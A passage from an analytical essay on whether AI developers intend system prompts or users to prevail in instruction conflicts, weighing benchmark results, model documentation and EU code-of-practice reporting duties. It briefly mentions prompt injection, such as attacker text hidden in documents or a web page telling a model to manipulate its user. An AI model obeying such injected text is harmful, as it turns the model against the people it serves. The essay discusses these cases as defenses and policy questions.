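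The gap has narrowed but not closed. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, GPT-5.4 satisfied 83.3% of the system message's constraints when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Meta also publishes its order of priority, but its Muse Spark model scored 80.3% on *IHEval*. Some of the remaining failures may occur because the tasks are difficult, not because the model followed the wrong party.

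A preference for the latest instruction cannot by itself explain Llama 3.1's results. Models learn to follow a user who changes their mind, and in *IHEval* they obeyed the newer of two user instructions 84.2% of the time. But if Llama had learned only to prefer the latest instruction, it would obey the first instruction equally often whether it came from the system or the user. Its negative delta means that it obeyed the first instruction less often when it came from the system.

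The scores fit three explanations. Meta may have trained this pattern on purpose. The model may have learned to discount system prompts because most of those in its training data had little bearing on the right answer. Or the pattern may come from the layout of the test, which places the user's instruction, but not the system's, beside the task.

Gemma 4 shows most directly that models can behave differently even when the developer's intent is the same. Google describes the system role in one model card for the whole family, and it presumably didn't want builders to control the 31B model but not the E2B. Yet the deltas run from +0.45 to −0.03. Someone who tested only the E2B would conclude that Google gave the builder no special authority, which is the opposite of what the 31B suggests.

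## How strongly do the published passages support a claim about intended priority?

Most of the passages on Llama, Qwen and Gemini are very weak evidence of whether the developers wanted the system prompt or the user to prevail when their instructions conflict. A reader who already suspected that the developers favored the system prompt can keep that view, but the support for it comes mainly from elsewhere. A description of training on labeled conflicts between system and user instructions would be much stronger evidence.

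### Three hypotheses and how to weigh them

Take a developer that describes its steerability training but publishes no ranking. What did it want to happen when a shop asks for French and a customer asks for English? There are three main possibilities:

- **System-first:** it wanted the system prompt to prevail in general, with exceptions for things like safety.
- **User-first:** it wanted the user's request, or simply the latest instruction, to prevail. Those are different rules, but they agree when the system prompt comes first and the user objects later.
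- **Unsettled:** it never settled on a general ranking. Perhaps nobody raised the question, or annotators decided each case as they saw fit.

The weight of a passage as evidence depends on how likely a developer would be to publish it under each hypothesis. Each of these probabilities is a likelihood, and dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 between system-first and user-first means that a system-first developer is 30 times as likely as a user-first developer to publish the passage. A ratio of 1 means that both are equally likely to publish it, so the passage gives no reason to choose between the hypotheses, even if it is long, detailed and true.

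Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with whatever the reader believed beforehand. For each hypothesis H:

P(H | passage) = P(H) × P(passage | H) / (the sum of this product over all three hypotheses)

Suppose a reader starts at 60% for system-first, 15% for user-first and 25% for unsettled. These numbers and all the likelihoods below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. OpenAI's Model Spec, Meta's order for Muse and Microsoft's draft code all put the builder above the user, which is some reason to lean toward system-first. But a developer with a clear rule is more likely to publish one, so those three may be a poor guide to the developers that published nothing.

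The table covers two kinds of passage. In the general kind, the developer writes that it trained the model on system prompts and that the model follows them well. In the other, the developer describes collecting conversations in which the user contradicts the system prompt, and labeling the reply that obeys the system prompt as better.

| | System-first | User-first | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
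| Before reading | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Likelihood of the general passage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.125 |
| **After the general passage** | **62%** | **12%** | **26%** |
| Likelihood of the labeled-conflict passage | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.180 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| **After the labeled-conflict passage** | **97%** | **1%** | **3%** |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

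The general passage provides almost no evidence about intended priority. Every developer wants personas and formats to work, whatever it thinks about conflicts between system and user instructions, so the likelihood ratio between system-first and unsettled is 1. The ratio between system-first and user-first is only 1.25, assuming a user-first developer would be slightly less keen to advertise system prompts.

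The other passage has a likelihood of only 0.3 because many system-first developers would never describe their data that fully. The conclusion depends only on the likelihood ratios, which are 30 and 15 because a developer that didn't favor the system prompt would rarely have such data to describe. The same distinction applies to what a model can learn from the DPO loss, since only labeled conflicts, not compatible pairs, can separate the two rules.

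A more skeptical reader might start at 20% for system-first and 40% for each of the others. The general passage would change these only slightly, to about 22%, 35% and 43%, while the labeled-conflict passage would change them to about 83%, 6% and 11%. So reading about labeled conflicts will mostly resolve a disagreement between two people about a developer's intended priority, while reading about steerability mostly will not.

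Adding more general passages doesn't help much either. Five independent passages, each with a ratio of 1.25, would together favor system-first over user-first by a factor of about 3 (1.25⁵). They still wouldn't favor system-first over unsettled, because each passage has a ratio of 1 for that comparison. The real passages also aren't independent. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card has the same sentence about post-training data as the company's other documents from that period, so finding it in four of them counts as one piece of evidence.

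### From feature claims to explicit rankings

Developers have made six kinds of statement that bear on priority. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of statement | What it adds | Main passages |
|---|---|---|
| Feature claim | The developer wants system prompts to work | Gemma 4's system role; Qwen-72B's four uses; Gemini 2.5's "language adherence"; Hermes 3's "exactly" |
| Training on varied prompts | It built data for this purpose | Qwen2.5's "robust system instruction"; Salamandra's generic prompts |
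| Judged consistency over turns | Someone compared replies, perhaps including some to users who objected | Llama 3's steerability data; Llama 2's Ghost Attention |
| Conflict rule for one setting | It settled at least one kind of conflict | Qwen3's last-flag rule; Gemini's training against injected instructions |
| Labeled conflicts | Training rewarded one party's instruction over another's | MAI-Thinking-1 |
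| Explicit ranking | The developer states the order | OpenAI's Model Spec; Muse; Microsoft's draft code |

Google's standard sentence about post-training data doesn't make it onto the scale, since a developer of any kind could have written it.

Some of the statements aren't about the builder and the user, so the order doesn't apply to them. Qwen3's last-flag rule does resolve conflicts, but it ranks a user's later messages above their earlier ones, so its ratio for the shop's question is close to 1. Google's injection training is similar. It involves conflicts with a known right answer, but the text the model should ignore is text that an attacker has hidden in a document.

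The Qwen2.5 entry could belong a step or two higher. If Alibaba's phrase about consistency meant that replies had to comply with the system prompt, and some users in the data objected, the entry would describe labeled conflicts. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* also describes a filter that makes this less likely. Alibaba scored the fine-tuning replies with several automatic systems and kept only those that all of them rated flawless. If one scorer checked for the French the shop required and another for the English the customer requested, no reply could satisfy both, and the conflict would drop out of the data. Conflicts would survive only if the scorers all gave priority to the same party's instruction, and Alibaba doesn't describe what they checked.

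Llama 3's training includes one detail that is mild evidence in the opposite direction from the steerability data. When Meta selected multilingual replies for fine-tuning, it first checked that each reply matched the language of the prompt. If a customer wrote in English to the French-only shop, such a check could throw out the French reply. But this isn't a user-first rule, because Meta was trying to prevent replies in the wrong language or script, and the only system prompts it mentions there are its own, which it used to improve format and readability.

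xAI's rule for Grok 4 Fast is an explicit ranking, but it leaves the builder and the user unranked, so for the shop's question it is worth little more than a feature claim.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the hardest to place, because Microsoft describes labeled conflicts without stating the order and calls them "adversarial". A developer that was happy to let customers change the language might still train its model to resist people trying to break it. If we allow for that by raising the likelihoods for user-first and unsettled to 0.1 each and leaving system-first at 0.3, the probability of system-first rises from the original 60% to about 82%, with the other two at about 7% and 11%. The gap between this 82% and the earlier 97% comes entirely from the word "adversarial".

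Explicit rankings have limits too. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to roast them. The model should generally do it, despite a policy against abuse, because that policy is a low-authority default that users may override. Similarly, ranking builders over users doesn't settle how to treat a builder's instruction that was only meant as a default. The spec also changes over time. OpenAI reorganized it around five core values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. Anyone who cites the spec as evidence of intent should therefore name the version in force when OpenAI trained the model.

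### Does persistence imply that the prompt binds?

There is a good case that even the weaker passages imply that system prompts were meant to take priority over user messages. Meta asked its Llama 3 annotators to judge how consistently the models followed a system prompt over a conversation. The developer writes the prompt once and is then absent, while the user can send new instructions at every turn. If any new message could cancel the prompt, its instructions would last only until a user contradicted them, and a customer could remove a product's persona with one sentence. On this reasoning, training for consistency is useful only if the prompt constrains the user as well as the model.

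The labels probably favored following the prompt too, since an annotator looking for consistency may count any departure from it as a lapse. Alibaba's advice to give a character requirements "to follow during the conversation" and Google's word "controllable" also fit this interpretation.

But drifting away from an instruction is different from letting a user override it. Suppose 1,000 customers talk to the French-only assistant and 980 of them never mention language. If the model switches to English after six turns, it breaks the shop's instruction in all 980 of those conversations, though none of those customers asked it to. A user-first developer has just as much reason to fix that as a system-first one, and they would disagree only about the 20 customers who did mention language.

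Meta used Ghost Attention to make instructions last through a conversation. It can't have been trying to protect a developer from a user, because the method attached each instruction to the user's own messages and didn't distinguish developer from user.

A system prompt may also give the user a choice, as the meal-planning prompt does by letting the user pick two or three days. A model that follows such a prompt with perfect consistency will defer to the user on that point at both turn 2 and turn 20, which is what a developer who puts the user first would want.

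The argument from persistence is much stronger for instructions whose only purpose is to restrain the user. A shop's instruction never to reveal a staff discount code is useless if the assistant reveals the code on request. If Meta had written that it trained Llama 3 to keep secrets or stay on topic over long conversations, the natural inference would be that it intended the system prompt to take priority over the user, at least for those instructions. Meta instead lists length, format, tone and persona. The first three work well as defaults. A children's learning app may need its persona to hold when a user asks for a different one, while a companion app may not.

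So the argument deserves some credit, which is why judged consistency ranks above varied prompts on the scale. To reflect this, one could lower the likelihood of Meta's passage to 0.35 under user-first and 0.4 under unsettled, and keep it at 0.5 under system-first. The reader who began at 60% for system-first, 15% for user-first and 25% for unsettled would then end at about 66%, 12% and 22%.

Builders want control, and developers want to please builders. That was true before Meta published anything and is already part of the reason for starting at 60%, so counting it again would give the argument too much credit.

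### What can silence show?

None of the main passages on Llama, Qwen or Gemini gives a general rule for whether the builder or the user takes priority. There are at least three possible explanations: the company left the rule out for brevity, keeps it secret, or has no such rule.

If a document doesn't say whether system or user instructions take priority, that is slight evidence that the developer has no settled ranking. A developer without a ranking can't publish one, while a developer with one may leave it out. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer puts the system prompt first, a 15% chance that it puts the user first, and a 25% chance that it has no ranking. If developers with a ranking omit it from technical reports 80% of the time, its absence from a report changes those probabilities to about 56%, 14% and 29%. If they omit it from short model cards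 98% of the time, its absence from a card barely changes them. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely a developer with a ranking would be to leave it out of that particular document.

It is a little surprising that Meta doesn't state in the Llama 3 report whether the builder's or the user's instructions take priority, since it gives steerability its own section and even describes how it dealt with too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its training data. Still, researchers tend to write about problems they noticed and fixed. If conflicts between builder and user rarely came up, Meta could have had a rule and seen no reason to mention it, or not noticed that it lacked one.

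Secrecy is a more serious possibility for Google. In its answers to Stanford CRFM's transparency index, Google repeatedly declines to give details about training data, saying they would help attackers. It declines to answer other questions, such as the size of the data, without giving a reason. When asked about instructions for the people who create data, Google cites a white paper on good practice, which includes giving workers "verified instructions and/or training materials". So it probably has written instructions and chose not to show them. It is unclear whether they cover conflicts between a system prompt and a user.

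However, security is a poor reason to hide a bare ranking, because an attacker learns little from the sentence "the builder outranks the user". OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all published such a ranking. Google is also generally open about intended behavior. *Our approach*, its page about the Gemini app, gives sample requests and describes the answers Google wants. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should warmly explain that it wasn't, note that some people may believe it was, and give some popular arguments. If a user asks for a letter on how lower taxes help communities, Gemini should write it. These examples have one user and no outside builder, so they don't raise the question of priority.

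The six criteria Alibaba published for judging Qwen2.5's replies are the closest thing to evidence of an unsettled policy, because they don't resolve the case of the French-only shop. If the annotators had only those criteria, nobody had settled the matter. But the criteria read like a summary, and there may be a longer guideline.

Better evidence would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
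|---|---|
| Brevity | The same rule in another document of that period; staff who state it readily when asked |
| Secrecy | Annotator guidelines or internal tests that contain a rule, which the company declines to release |
| No policy | Guidelines that leave conflicts to the annotator; annotators who label the same conflict differently; product teams that give different answers |

A developer's response to complaints would also be informative. If a shop reported that customers keep persuading its assistant to stop using French, a system-first developer would treat this as a bug. A user-first developer would reply that the model is working as intended, and a developer with no policy might give either answer, depending on which employee responded. An internal test of such conflicts would be even more informative, because whoever writes the test has to define what counts as a pass.

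Chan (2026), a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, makes a similar suggestion to regulators in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Chan treats evaluations, advertisements and descriptions of training data as indirect evidence of what a company intends. For example, a company that tests its model for sycophancy presumably doesn't want a sycophantic model. But Chan uses such evidence as grounds for asking the company whether it left something out, and doesn't suggest that regulators fill in the answer themselves.

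### What companies must tell the EU's AI Office

In Europe, a regulator can in fact ask. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones. For each such model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.1, the report has to include a specification of how the company intends the model to operate:

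- the principles that the model should follow
- how it should "prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions"
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt.

The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report, which doesn't need to contain the specification.

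The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies have to publish only a summarized version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't mention the specification, so a company could comply fully without ever publishing its ranking.

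Even the AI Office may not learn how a model handles everyday conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Chan gives user instructions that conflict with the system prompt as an example of what the measure covers, but argues that it probably extends only to conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. OpenAI's spec has more than 30 principles, which by Chan's count makes over 800 potential pairwise conflicts, and documenting every one would be an extreme burden. On this reading, a company has to explain what its model does when a web page tells it to manipulate the user, but could leave out what it does when a customer of the French-only shop asks for English.

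Chan also argues that signatories can't reply that they have no intentions, because the code's wording is "how" they intend the model to operate, without the qualifier "if available" that gives companies leeway elsewhere. If Chan is right, a developer with an unsettled policy would have to settle at least the dangerous conflicts before it could fill in the report. This is one researcher's interpretation, and the brief includes a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice.

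The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Alibaba and Meta aren't on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

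Companies that stay out of the code must still follow the underlying law. According to Chan, the Commission expects them to explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, the main legal basis for the code's reporting commitment.

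The companies have chosen to publish some of what they report. OpenAI can meet much of Measure 7.1 with a link to the Model Spec. Google's public "Safety & Security Report" on Gemini 4 Argon covers safeguards and risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are the subjects the code calls for in a public summary. If Google has kept its commitment, the AI Office should also have a statement of how Argon is meant to prioritize instructions, at least where a conflict could be dangerous.

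Such a filing probably does not exist for the models behind the main Llama and Qwen passages. Meta and Alibaba released these models before the code came out in July 2025, and neither company has signed it since.
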